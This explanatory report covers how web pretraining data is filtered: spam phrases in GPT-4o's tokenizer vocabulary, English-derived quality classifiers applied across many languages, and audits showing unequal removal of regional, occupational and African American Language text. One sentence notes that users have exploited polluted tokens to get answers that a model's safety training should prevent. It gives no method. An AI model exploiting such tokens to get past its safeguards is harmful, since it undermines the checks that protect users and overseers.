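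The Chinese models' vocabularies should be interpreted with similar caution. Alibaba built Qwen's vocabulary by adding common Chinese characters and words to GPT-4's. If its engineers took those words from a list free of spam, the vocabulary would be clean no matter how much spam was in the training text. DeepSeek trained its tokenizer on 24 gigabytes of multilingual text, which is tiny compared with a modern pretraining corpus and much easier to clean. These vocabularies show that a developer can avoid polluted tokens, but they don't show how well the rest of the data was filtered.

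### Whether GPT-4o itself learned from the spam

Spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary don't prove that the model trained on spam. Developers usually train the tokenizer early and keep improving their filters for months afterwards. Sander Land, an engineer at the AI company Cohere, told MIT Technology Review that the tokenizer's training text sometimes differs from the model's for this reason. OpenAI could have built the vocabulary from a raw crawl and then removed most of the spam before training GPT-4o.

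How the models respond to the tokens gives some evidence. Zhang and colleagues asked several OpenAI models to explain polluted and normal Chinese tokens, with DeepSeek-V3 judging the answers. They also asked the models to repeat each token and counted only exact matches. This table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Explain normal | Explain polluted | Repeat normal | Repeat polluted |
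|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| o3-mini | 89.0 | 30.7 | 89.6 | 33.1 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo serves as a control because it uses the older vocabulary, which splits the same phrases into several common tokens. Its score for explaining phrases still falls by 14 points on the polluted ones, which suggests that some of them are obscure. GPT-4o's score falls by 44 points, so about 30 of those points probably come from the tokens themselves. Repetition tests the tokens more directly, because a model doesn't have to understand a phrase to copy it. GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes in repetition, while GPT-4o failed on nearly half of the polluted tokens.

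The usual explanation for such failures is that the tokens are undertrained, meaning they are in the vocabulary but almost absent from the model's training text. A model represents each token by a vector, which starts out random and becomes meaningful as the model trains on text containing the token. If the token hardly ever appears, the vector stays close to meaningless. The most famous case is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that made ChatGPT produce bizarre, unrelated text. The username was probably in the text used to build the tokenizer but not in the text used to train the model. Land adds that models fail in different ways. LLaMA-3 treats such a token as an empty space, while another model, which Land thinks was Gemini, responded with an essay about El Niño.

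Zhang and colleagues instead think the phrases did appear in GPT-4o's pretraining data, but only in long runs of spam, and never in the later stages that train a model to answer questions. The model would then associate each phrase mainly with other spam. As evidence, they report that models given one polluted token tend to produce related ones, which would not happen if the token's vector were random. But the only training text they examined was the one news page from mC4, which may have little in common with OpenAI's data.

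Training on many pages like the one from mC4 would have given GPT-4o plenty of practice at repeating spam phrases, so its failures to repeat them fit undertraining better than heavy exposure to spam. But it repeated 54.2% of the polluted tokens correctly, which would be very hard if they had never appeared in its training text. Some of the tokens were probably nearly absent from that text, and others were not.

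Results from GPT-5 are similarly mixed. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 forum post, describes asking OpenAI's models to translate unusual Chinese tokens four times each. Of the 49 tokens listed, GPT-5 translated 18 correctly every time and failed every time on 19. A model isn't shown the characters in a token, so it can't work out the meaning from them. The post therefore argues that GPT-5's training data must have included the 18 tokens, some of which are phrases from adult websites.

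That seems right, but the phrases need not have come from spam pages. The tokens that the models recognised tended to have more search results on GitHub, a code-sharing site where programmers also publish lists of banned words for content moderation. A model could learn what a pornographic phrase means from such a list even if OpenAI had removed every pornography site. The tokens in the post were chosen by the length of their vectors in gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has released. One commenter objected that many things affect that length and that only ablations could settle the question. The translation results don't depend on how the vectors are interpreted, but they may not be typical because of how the tokens were chosen.

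It seems most likely that OpenAI removed much, but not all, of the Chinese spam after building the vocabulary. This would explain why the models recognize some of these phrases and not others. But nobody outside OpenAI can say how much spam was left. If the cleaning was thorough, the 0.5% estimate describes a sample that was barely used to train GPT-4o itself.

Polluted tokens can also be a security problem, because users have sometimes exploited them to get answers that a model's safety training should prevent.

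### Later models with the same vocabulary

OpenAI has kept using this vocabulary, which it calls o200k. The copy of the company's software in Gemfury's *tiktoken / model.py* assigns it to GPT-4o, o1 and o3, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 use the older one. Zhang and colleagues list GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5 among the models that share it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI says it added tokens that mark the parts of a conversation, for a total of 201,088. The change log in Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.2.0* (2026) shows that the merges are the same, so the vocabulary still contains the spam phrases.

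There is little evidence on whether models after GPT-5 use GPT-4o's vocabulary. *The Invisible Upgrade*, an undated newsletter article, reports that the whole GPT-5 series and all of OpenAI's then-current models use it, but it is unclear whether GPT-6 does.

Replacing a vocabulary takes a lot of compute because a model learns a vector for every token, so at least part of the model must be retrained. Land advises preventing the problem by applying the same filters to the tokenizer's sample as to the model's training text. When a developer reuses an old vocabulary, polluted tokens in the new model are evidence about text sampled years earlier. The polluted tokens in GPT-5 date from 2024 or before, and the filters OpenAI used on GPT-5's own training text may have been much better.

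## Quality classifiers and the standard of quality they carry across languages

Rules and spam filters detect particular faults, such as repeated lines or the name of a casino. A quality classifier scores the whole page, and developers keep the highest-scoring pages, often only the top tenth. In practice, "quality" means either that a page resembles a set of example texts or that it scores well on a written rubric. The best-known examples and rubrics are in English, and developers now use them, directly or through translation, to filter pages in about a hundred languages.

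### Three ways to score a page

A perplexity filter uses Wikipedia as its example of good writing. *CCNet* scores each web page with a small model trained on that language's Wikipedia and sorts the pages into three groups of equal size, so a third of the pages in every language end up in the best group, however good or bad that language's pages are overall. The standard also varies by language. A model trained on the Dagbani Wikipedia, which has many untranslated English articles, would give English pages good scores.

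For GPT-3, announced in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell preferred texts from ordinary web pages. The preferred texts were Wikipedia articles, books and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. The ordinary pages came from raw Common Crawl. The classifier gave each page a score *s* between 0 and 1, and OpenAI kept the page with probability (2 − *s*)^(−9). A page that scored 1 was always kept, while one that scored 0.9 had a 42% chance and one that scored 0.5 had a 2.6% chance. Even a page that scored 0 had a 1 in 512 chance, so a few pages unlike the preferred texts remained in the data.

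The DCLM classifier also compares preferred texts with ordinary pages, but its preferred texts come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly AI-written instructions and answers, and from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations (Chen, Guo and colleagues, *MuRating*, 2025). A page scores well if its wording resembles a helpful answer, so the classifier would favour a chatty explanation of tides where GPT-3's would favour an encyclopedia article.

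FineWeb-Edu uses a rubric instead of examples. Its classifier predicts the grade that a language model, Meta's Llama 3, would give. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, reprint the rubric with a line added about the page's language. A page earns up to five points, one at a time:

1. It has some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also has advertising.
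2. It covers elements of education, though perhaps superficially or in a disorganised way.
3. It is coherent and introduces key concepts from school curricula.
4. It resembles a textbook chapter or tutorial, at a level no higher than grade school.
5. It is outstanding for teaching at primary or grade school and has no complex content.

FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score at least three points. An advanced article on protein folding can't get the top score, and no point depends on whether the page's claims are true.

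These standards select different text, and models trained on that text have different strengths. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, compared them in English, along with a classifier of their own. They trained one model of a billion parameters on each dataset:

| Training data | ARC-Challenge (science) | MMLU (exams) | HellaSwag (continuations) | TriviaQA (trivia) |
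|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, rules only | 30.1% | 30.3% | 59.3% | 3.7% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.5% | 34.7% | 57.0% | 3.2% |
| DCLM | 35.3% | 31.6% | 59.6% | 12.4% |
| FineWeb with Messmer and colleagues' classifier | 35.5% | 34.0% | 60.4% | 8.2% |

FineWeb-Edu gives the best results on school science and exams but the worst on everyday continuations. There is only one model per dataset, so the small differences may be noise, but the eight-point gain in science probably isn't.

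### One classifier per language

Messmer and colleagues built FineWeb2-HQ by training a separate classifier for each of 20 languages. Their good examples are exam questions, conversations with AI assistants, and instructions with answers, some written by people and many generated from templates. The procedure for each language is:

1. Take up to 80,000 good examples and an equal number of random FineWeb2 pages.
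2. Use XLM-RoBERTa, a transformer that covers 100 languages, to turn the first 512 tokens of each text into a vector of 768 numbers.
3. Train a small neural network to predict from the vector whether the text is one of the good examples.
4. Score every FineWeb2 page in the language and keep the top 10%.

Some of the random pages are good, and the network learns to give them low scores. The method works only if good pages are a small minority of the sample.

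The filter helped in all five languages the team tested. The score on CMMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions, rose from 30.1% to 33.1%. Models trained on the filtered text could match the exam scores of a baseline trained on unfiltered text with about 15% as much training.

The choice of examples matters a great deal. When the team took its examples only from INCLUDE, a collection of regional exam questions, the resulting models ranked below models trained without a classifier. Most of the German questions in INCLUDE come from driving licence tests, so the German classifier favoured web pages that resemble a driving test. INCLUDE's small size may have hurt the results as much as its subject matter.

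Chen and colleagues object that using benchmark questions as examples could contaminate later tests. Messmer and colleagues checked for this by removing every page that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark. In French the filtered model kept the same average rank, and in English it got slightly worse but still beat the baseline, so copied questions don't explain the gains. The check can't rule out that a classifier trained on exam questions selects text that is unusually good preparation for exams.

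### Translating English judgments

Collecting good examples in every language is difficult, so Chen and colleagues transfer English judgments by translation. They used four automatic raters to choose the better page in each of 300,000 pairs of English pages: the DCLM classifier, the FineWeb-Edu classifier, GPT-4o with a prompt about educational value, and AskLLM, which prompts a language model to judge whether a text would be useful for training.

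A new model, MuRater, then learns a score for each page. If *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ are the scores of pages A and B, the probability that A is better is:

P(A better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ)))

Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities match the votes. If three of the four raters prefer A, the target is 75%, which corresponds to a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.1.

GPT-4o translated the pairs into 17 languages, and each translated pair kept its English votes. Chen and colleagues used comparisons because absolute marks change more under translation. When GPT-4o graded the same texts from 1 to 10 in Arabic and Spanish, the marks often differed, especially for texts of middling quality, but its choices between two texts barely changed. The training data also pairs translations of the same page into two languages, with a target of 50% for each, to keep language from affecting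 the score.

Models trained on MuRater's selection averaged 51.0% over three groups of tasks in 18 languages, compared with 48.7% for models trained on a random selection with 50% more text. In the 13 languages that FineWeb2-HQ also covers, models trained on MuRater's selection scored 51.8% and those trained on FineWeb2-HQ scored 49.0%.

MuRater learns only from pages originally written in English, so for Chinese it learns what a good English page looks like in translation rather than what a good Chinese page looks like. Chen and colleagues also tried translating pages from other languages into English for rating, and that version averaged 50.0%. They think the English-first version scored higher because English pages cover more topics and styles. Another possible reason is that many of the benchmarks are translations from English. On a group of exams adapted to particular countries, the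 two versions scored almost the same (32.0% and 31.9%), and on CMMLU the version that learned from originally Chinese pages scored slightly higher (34.7% to 34.0%).

### One classifier for many languages

A third approach is to train a single classifier on examples pooled from many languages. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, extending the FineWeb2-HQ examples to over a hundred languages and adding more AI conversations and Wikipedia-based texts. They tested the classifier with one-billion-parameter models in four languages. It did better than a single-language classifier in Chinese (42.4% against 41.9%), Spanish (38.6% against 37.5%) and Arabic (37.6% against 37.1%), and slightly worse in French (40.6% against 40.9%).

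These differences are hard to interpret because chance can shift the scores by nearly as much. When the team drew a different random sample of examples for the single-language classifiers, the French score fell by 0.8 points and the Spanish one rose by 0.8.

A classifier can also filter a language it was not trained to classify. One trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages much as the French classifier did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. A French model trained on the pages this classifier selected scored 41.5%, compared with 40.9% for one trained on the French classifier's selection. XLM-RoBERTa gives similar vectors to texts with similar content in different languages, so a standard learned in one language can transfer to another.

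It is less clear what transfers. Turki and colleagues suggest that it could be coherence and density of information, but acknowledge that it could also be Wikipedia's formatting or a question-and-answer layout. Their examples support both explanations. The French classifier scored a grammatical but meaningless passage about "a bottle of life" at 0.996, while the pooled classifier scored it at 0.02, so the pooled classifier seems more sensitive to meaning. But on a larger set of artificial nonsense, this advantage was much smaller in Spanish and disappeared in Chinese. The pooled classifier also raised the score of a French school essay on poetry from 0.13 to 0.999, but it may simply have recognised the essay's headings, which mark the introduction, thesis, antithesis and conclusion.

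### English scores for a hundred languages

Sabolčec and colleagues combined translation with the pooled approach. Their method gives original pages the scores that English classifiers assign to their translations:

1. Take a random 0.1% of the FineWeb2 pages in its 100 largest languages, about 5 million pages.
2. Translate them into English with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, preserving the style and even the typos.
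3. Score each translation with the English FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifier.
4. Train a small network to predict that score from a vector of the original page, and add about a million English pages to its training data.
5. Use the network to score the whole corpus, without any further translation, and keep the top 10% of pages in each language.

The team deliberately started from pages in other languages so that the classifier would learn from the real multilingual web. The standard of quality is still entirely English, so a Chinese essay gets a high score if the FineWeb-Edu classifier would rate an English version of it as educational.

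The team compared the results with those of earlier filters, using average scores on nine groups of benchmarks:

| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb and FineWeb2, rules only | 38.52% | 44.00% | 52.85% |
| FineWeb2-HQ and its English equivalent | 40.94% | 44.96% | 53.02% |
| Turki and colleagues' pooled classifier | 41.21% | 45.06% | 53.36% |
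| Adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier | 41.41% | 45.01% | 53.19% |
| Adapted DCLM classifier | 40.87% | 45.28% | 53.44% |

At 1 billion parameters, the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier raised the average from 38.52% to 41.41%. At 8 billion, the adapted DCLM classifier gave the best result, raising the average from 52.85% to 53.44%. The second gain is much smaller, but the table can't show whether filtering matters less for larger models, because the two experiments differed. The small models trained on filtered text from the start, whereas the 8-billion-parameter model had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, and the team changed only the last 63 billion, less than 1% of the total.

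Much of the first gain comes from two English sets of school science questions, ARC and OpenBookQA. Their scores rose by 10.2 and 5.6 points, which accounts for about 60% of the increase in the average. Scores on the six multilingual groups rose by an average of only 1.7 points. One would expect this from a filter that selects text for its value in school, and it means the overall average gain overstates how much the method helps other languages.

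The English standard of quality can transfer to other languages without training on them. Filtering with a version of the network trained only on English pages still produced a model that scored 40.78%. To test less common languages, the team compared real web pages with AI-written encyclopedia articles. The network could tell them apart even in languages it hadn't been trained on, which for some versions included Basque. It gave lower scores overall in those languages, so a fixed cut-off of three points would remove too many of their pages.

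For languages outside the top 100, the team compared the network's scores with those of three large language models that applied the FineWeb-Edu rubric. The scores nearly always rose and fell together. The exceptions were Asháninka, a language of Peru, with one model, and Hote, a language of Papua New Guinea, with another. This is good evidence that the network learned the rubric, but it can't show that the rubric suits these languages, because the three models used the same one.

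### Testing for cultural bias

Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that their adaptation doesn't inherently introduce regional or cultural bias. Their main evidence is two comparisons between the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier and the pooled one from Turki and colleagues. In the first, they trained separate models of a billion parameters for four languages and tested them on INCLUDE:

| Classifier | Chinese | Japanese | French | Portuguese | Average |
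|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turki and colleagues' pooled classifier | 35.78% | 34.53% | 39.38% | 31.40% | 35.27% |
| Adapted FineWeb-Edu | 33.58% | 36.53% | 41.53% | 32.30% | 35.98% |
| Adapted FineWeb-Edu, English pages only | 35.41% | 34.53% | 37.71% | 33.39% | 35.26% |

Chinese is the only language where the adapted classifier did worse than the pooled one, with 183 correct answers against 195. INCLUDE has only 545 Chinese questions, so the gap could easily be chance.

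The second comparison tested the 8-billion-parameter model on CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs in different countries. The model averaged 61.64% with the adapted classifier and 61.43% with the pooled one. On China the scores were 57.63% and 54.24%, which are consistent with 34 and 32 right answers out of only 59 questions. With the classifier trained only on English pages, the average was 59.31%, so training on other languages may help the classifier keep some cultural knowledge.

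These results support only the claim that carrying the FineWeb-Edu standard into other languages does no more damage than using another filter. If both filters removed every page of oral history, their scores could still be equal. Neither comparison includes a model trained on unfiltered text, and even the "before" score on CulturalBench comes from a model trained on less data. Sabolčec and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion holds "provided the base English classifier and embedding models are unbiased", which is the assumption that most needs testing.

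The FineWeb-Edu prompt, which has been described as culture-neutral, is neutral in the sense that it names no country. But it rewards text that resembles a textbook and fits a school curriculum, and some kinds of knowledge fit that description much better than others. A history of the Chinese civil service examinations would score well, while a grandmother's advice about which mushrooms to pick might not, even if it were just as accurate and harder to find elsewhere.

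There is some evidence against a large loss of regional knowledge. In the main experiments, which include unfiltered text, the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier raised INCLUDE scores from 28.17% to 29.13% at 1 billion parameters and from 38.04% to 38.20% at 8 billion. The results from Turki and colleagues are more mixed. A single-language Arabic classifier lowered the INCLUDE score from 30.3% to 26.8%, even though INCLUDE questions were among its good examples, while the pooled classifier left the score almost unchanged. INCLUDE tests what people learn for exams, so even a good score is weak evidence that a model knows about dialects, customs or local memory. A more direct test is to audit whose pages classifiers reject.

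### How many pages to keep

All four projects set the cut-off as a share of each language's pages instead of using one score for every language. A single score would be unfair because typical scores differ between languages. Among the top 10% of pages in each language, MuRater's average score for Japanese was 74% of its average for Chinese, and its average for Tagalog was 69%. Chen and colleagues attribute part of these differences to poorer translation into some languages and part to the text itself.

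Keeping a fixed share of each language's pages has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how much good text the language has. Suppose 14% of the pages in one language are worth keeping and only 6% in another. Keeping the top 10% in both discards more than a quarter of the good pages in the first language and leaves a corpus in the second that is 40% poor pages, even if the classifier ranks every good page above every poor one.

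Turki and colleagues tested whether 10% was too strict for their pooled classifier:

| Language | No classifier | Top 10% | Top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 39.54% | 40.64% | 42.09% |
| Spanish | 36.35% | 38.55% | 38.97% |
| Chinese | 40.24% | 42.36% | 42.11% |

The French result is fairly convincing, since the gain from keeping more pages is nearly twice the change from redrawing the classifier's examples. The largest French improvement was on INCLUDE, where the model answered 198 of 419 questions correctly instead of 177, so some of the pages the stricter filter discarded probably held knowledge about France and other French-speaking places. The Spanish gain is smaller than the effect of redrawing the examples, and the Chinese score fell slightly, so this evidence alone gives little reason to change the cut-off for either language.

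Messmer and colleagues found that keeping 10% of pages worked better than keeping 15% or 20%, but they averaged the results for Chinese, German and French, which could hide a different optimum for French. The best share also depended on the classifier, and keeping 20% worked best when they trained it without the largest set of examples. Keeping 10% of the pages also doesn't always keep 10% of the text. One of their fastText classifiers kept 12% of the Chinese tokens but 6% of the French ones, because it preferred longer pages in Chinese and shorter pages in French.

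When a language has less text, strict filtering means repeating the same pages more often in training. FineWeb2 has much less Arabic than French, so Messmer and colleagues kept 56% of the Arabic pages. Turki and colleagues tried stricter cut-offs and repeated the remaining text to fill the same training budget, ten times for the top 10%. The score was 37.6% with 56% of the pages, 37.1% with 20% and 37.0% with 10%. It was also 37.1% with no classifier, so the stricter cut-offs removed the whole benefit of filtering. Similarly, Mohri and colleagues found that larger English models did best with no filter if they trained for long enough.

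### A forum, a folk tale, a recipe and a propaganda article

None of these projects reports scores for the four kinds of text below, but their examples and rubrics suggest roughly how each kind would score.

Residents on a village forum might discuss a dry well and a change to the bus timetable. The spelling is informal and half the posts are a few words long, so the thread would have high perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. It might earn one point under the FineWeb-Edu rubric. The DCLM classifier could score it higher, since some of its training examples come from a forum, but only if somebody in the thread explains how the well works.

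Turki and colleagues come close to testing this case. They trained a second version of their classifier to reject fluent pages that the first version had placed in the third quarter of its ranking. As an example, they give a French school's notices about enrolment and a newspaper collection, which they call flawlessly written but "hyper-local, administrative, and transient". Rejecting such pages raised the French average from 40.6% to 41.5%. No benchmark has a question about that school, so the experiment could only measure the benefits of removing its notices. The notices might be more useful than another introduction to photosynthesis for training a model that has to help people in that town.

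MuRater's selection did worse than random pages on StoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a short story (67.7% against 69.3%). The random selection had 50% more text, which may account for some of the gap, but MuRater's selection did better on most other tests despite the same disadvantage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rater performs poorly on narrative and creative writing because the English raters behind it focus on facts. For example, a folk tale with good grammar and a clear structure explains nothing, and it would probably score higher if it appeared in a school reader with a list of questions at the end.

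Religious and traditional texts can also get very different scores from similar classifiers. The French classifier in the study by Turki and colleagues gave a French psalm a score of almost zero, while a classifier trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan gave it 0.994. Whether such a text stays in the corpus can depend on which languages the designers used to train the classifier.

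The three methods would treat recipes differently. A perplexity filter would often reject them because lists of ingredients look nothing like Wikipedia. Recipes would probably do better with DCLM's classifier, which was trained on instructions and answers, since a recipe is a set of instructions. Under the FineWeb-Edu rubric, a bare recipe for dumplings might get one or two points, and one that explains why the dough has to rest might get three.

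The nearest real example is a Danish page about growing deutzia, a garden shrub. Sabolčec and colleagues print it with a score of 3 from one of their judges, just enough to pass FineWeb-Edu's cut-off. The page appears to be a machine translation from English. One Danish sentence contains a stray English possessive ending, and the judge's comments mention the US Department of Agriculture's climate zones, which are of limited use to a gardener in Denmark. The judge praised the page's clarity and noted only that the zones might need some explanation. A terse recipe by a Danish cook could easily score lower.

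A well-written propaganda article would do best of the four. Suppose a government agency publishes a history of a famous dam for schoolchildren, with clear headings and a glossary, and leaves out the villages that the reservoir flooded. Its formal style would give it low perplexity, and it could earn four points on the rubric, which has no criterion for accuracy or completeness. AskLLM's prompt excludes harmful, racist and sexist content, so it might catch open hatred, but this article has none. A correction posted by a former resident on the village forum would probably score lower than the article.

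## Unequal removal of dialects, regions and occupations

Removal is unequal when comparable texts have different chances of staying in the corpus depending on who wrote them or where. For example, two students' reports on similar football matches, one from a village and one from a city, should have about the same chance of being kept. A filter that keeps a larger share of court rulings than of recipes isn't necessarily unfair, because the two kinds of text are not comparable.

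Overall removal rates can mislead because a filter may remove a larger share of one country's pages than another's even when it treats comparable pages alike. Suppose a filter removes 30% of product catalogues and 5% of essays, regardless of country. If catalogues make up 60% of the pages from country A and 20% of those from country B, and the rest are essays, the filter removes 20% of A's pages and 10% of B's. The corpus still loses a larger share of A's text, but this is because the filter removes catalogues more often and they make up more of A's pages.

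Filters can remove more of some groups' writing than others' without anyone intending it. A developer who chooses Wikipedia as the model of good writing, or sets a minimum page length, is usually trying to remove junk. But filters measure vocabulary, topic and page length, which all depend partly on a writer's dialect, location and job.

### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 student newspaper articles from 1,410 US high schools, published between 2010 and 2019. School newspapers suit this test because they are much the same kind of publication everywhere, and public statistics describe each school and its surroundings.

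The team then ran a regression on 968 of the schools, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. These are the statistically significant effects on a newspaper's average score, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Difference between two schools | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Entirely rural county instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| All local adults have degrees instead of none | +5.9 |
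| Public school instead of private | +1.5 |
| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. For example, the regression predicts a gap of about 13 points between two schools. One is a city school with 2,000 students, in an area where homes cost $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees. The other has 250 students and is in a county that is 80% rural, where homes cost $100,000 and 15% of adults have degrees.

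The study measured articles' scores, not how many articles the filter removed. Under GPT-3's rule, an article that scored 0.36 had a 1.2% chance of being kept, twice the 0.6% chance of one that scored 0.23. These figures don't give removal rates for whole schools, because a school newspaper's average can combine very high and very low scores.

It is also hard to tell which factors matter. Together they explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and many of them overlap. Home values and rural location stopped being significant when Gururangan and colleagues added the local 2016 Republican vote share.

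The regression doesn't account for what the students wrote about, which affects the scores much more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and doubling an article's length added 9 points. If city newspapers publish more politics and longer articles, topic and length explain part of the gap between schools, as in the catalogue example above.

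In the team's other tests, the filter's scores had little to do with human judgments of quality, so it is hard to defend the filter by arguing that schools with more money publish better writing. On 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign students, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' marks was only 0.12. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, and essays on whether to travel in a guided group averaged 0.05. Articles from factually unreliable news sites scored about as well as articles from reliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored worse than fan fiction.

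The sample isn't representative, since every school used the same website template. Gururangan and colleagues think it probably misses both the poorest schools, which may have no website, and the richest, which may have built their own. The filter also dates from 2020, and the newer classifiers in the previous section use different criteria.

### Ten filters on 10.3 million websites

In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues found 10.3 million sites in Common Crawl with an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves, and took one other page at random from each site. They used software to extract the owner's occupation and country from the "about" page and to classify the owner as a person or an organisation. The country labels were about 91% accurate.

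The team ran ten filters on the random pages: Gopher's rules, five quality models and four language identification tools. Developers set different thresholds for the quality models and language tools, so the team simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages under each. Two of the language tools, CLD2 and langdetect, gave many pages the same score, so their cuts were smaller, at 5.2% and 8.7%.

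#### Regions

CLD2 removed pages from East Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Gopher's rules produced a much smaller difference, removing 31% of East Asian pages and 26% of Northern European ones.

Topics explain only part of the CLD2 result. About 29% of the East Asian sites were in a group about manufacturing and equipment, and CLD2 removed 13% of that group's pages worldwide, compared with about 5% of other pages. If CLD2 removed East Asian pages at the usual rate for their topics, it would remove about 7% of them, or 1.4 times the overall rate, well short of the observed 2.4 times. In the team's own regression, which accounted for topic, page length and type of owner, all four language tools still gave pages from Asia lower scores than pages from any other continent.

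Lucy and colleagues read the paragraphs that the tools had labelled as not English and found two reasons for the label. Some paragraphs were in English but full of local names of people, places and products. Others were in another language, because many sites mix languages or include translations. Because the tools score whole pages, the English parts of such sites can be lost with the rest. The audit may understate the problem, since it included only pages that fastText had already scored above 0.5 for English.

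The team also checked whether filters remove less text from rich countries and found no significant relationship between removal rates and gross domestic product. Three filters showed weak correlations at first, but these came entirely from China, which has a huge economy and often had the highest removal rate. The team measured the total size of each economy rather than income per person, so this result is weak evidence about how filters treat people in poor countries.

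#### Individuals and occupations

Lucy and colleagues found that individuals' pages did better than organisations' pages. They had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay for professional editing. Gopher's rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. When the team kept only the tenth of pages that its copy of GPT-3's classifier scored highest, 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations' pages remained. Many organisations are shops, whose pages tend to be short, repetitive and full of product codes. But individuals also did better within most topics under every filter except a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites.

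Differences between occupations were larger. The table shows the occupations that did best and worst under each quality model. If occupation made no difference, every figure would be about 10%.

| Examples of good text | Most often in the top tenth | Most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links (as for GPT-3) | Correspondents (38%) | Home inspectors (33%) |
| Reddit links | Game developers (43%) | Home inspectors (31%) |
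| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents (32%) | Quilters (25%) |
| Wikipedia, with a classifier | Laureates (35%) | Wedding planners (21%) |
| Wikipedia, with perplexity | Law clerks (30%) | Jewellery designers (17%) |

Differences in topic explain most of this unequal removal. Reddit users share many links about games and few about house inspections, and Wikipedia articles often cite news reports. Gopher's rules don't use example texts, but they removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages and 16% of counsellors' pages. Pages that mainly show pictures often fail the minimum length because they have little text.

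All five quality models gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, according to American ratings of prestige. Pay was a significant predictor only for the perplexity filter and Gopher's rules. There is little sign that the filters respond to status itself, but a model trained on the filtered pages would still miss more of what home inspectors know than of what correspondents know.

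These simulations apply one filter at a time. A real pipeline applies several in a row, and the losses could overlap or add up. The audit also predates the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, and it leaves out people who write on forums and social media instead of their own websites.

### African American Language in pretraining corpora

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, used by many African Americans. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly, and "he at home" leaves out "is". *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente et al., 2025) measured how much AAL twelve open corpora contain and how filters treat it. The paper compared AAL with White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia.

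To find AAL, they used a detector trained on tweets, which estimates how closely a text matches the language of different demographic groups. It flagged very few documents in any corpus:

| Corpus | Share of documents flagged as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% (± 0.09) |
| C4 without its list of banned words | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
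| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The share of AAL text in RedPajama-v2 is about 200 times the share in FineWeb-Edu, but these corpora differ in many ways. FineWeb is a better comparison because FineWeb-Edu is a subset of it. The educational classifier used to select that subset reduced the AAL share by a factor of about 30. This doesn't prove a bias against AAL grammar, because a filter for teaching material would reject most song lyrics and casual posts in any dialect.

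C4's word list also had an uneven effect. It removed 37% of the flagged documents but only about 8% of all documents.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 pages that the detector had labelled as AAL and as White Mainstream English. Thirteen filters scored the White Mainstream English pages higher on average, which would make those pages more likely to be kept. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising given Wikipedia's formal style.

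The count of 13 includes filters with both small and large gaps in their scores, so it doesn't show how many more AAL pages the filters would remove. The AAL pages were also about a third shorter on average, and both earlier audits found that longer pages tend to get higher quality scores, so length could explain some of the gap.

#### How much of the flagged text is AAL

A more serious problem is the detector. Three native speakers of AAL who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics read 1,054 texts that it had flagged in C4, and they often found no AAL features at all:

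| Probability of AAL, according to the detector | C4 documents | Share with AAL features, according to readers |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 90% | 120 | 23.0% |

The detector was right less often when it was more confident, the opposite of what a good detector would do. Many of the texts it flagged were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne, which resemble spammers' keyword stuffing.

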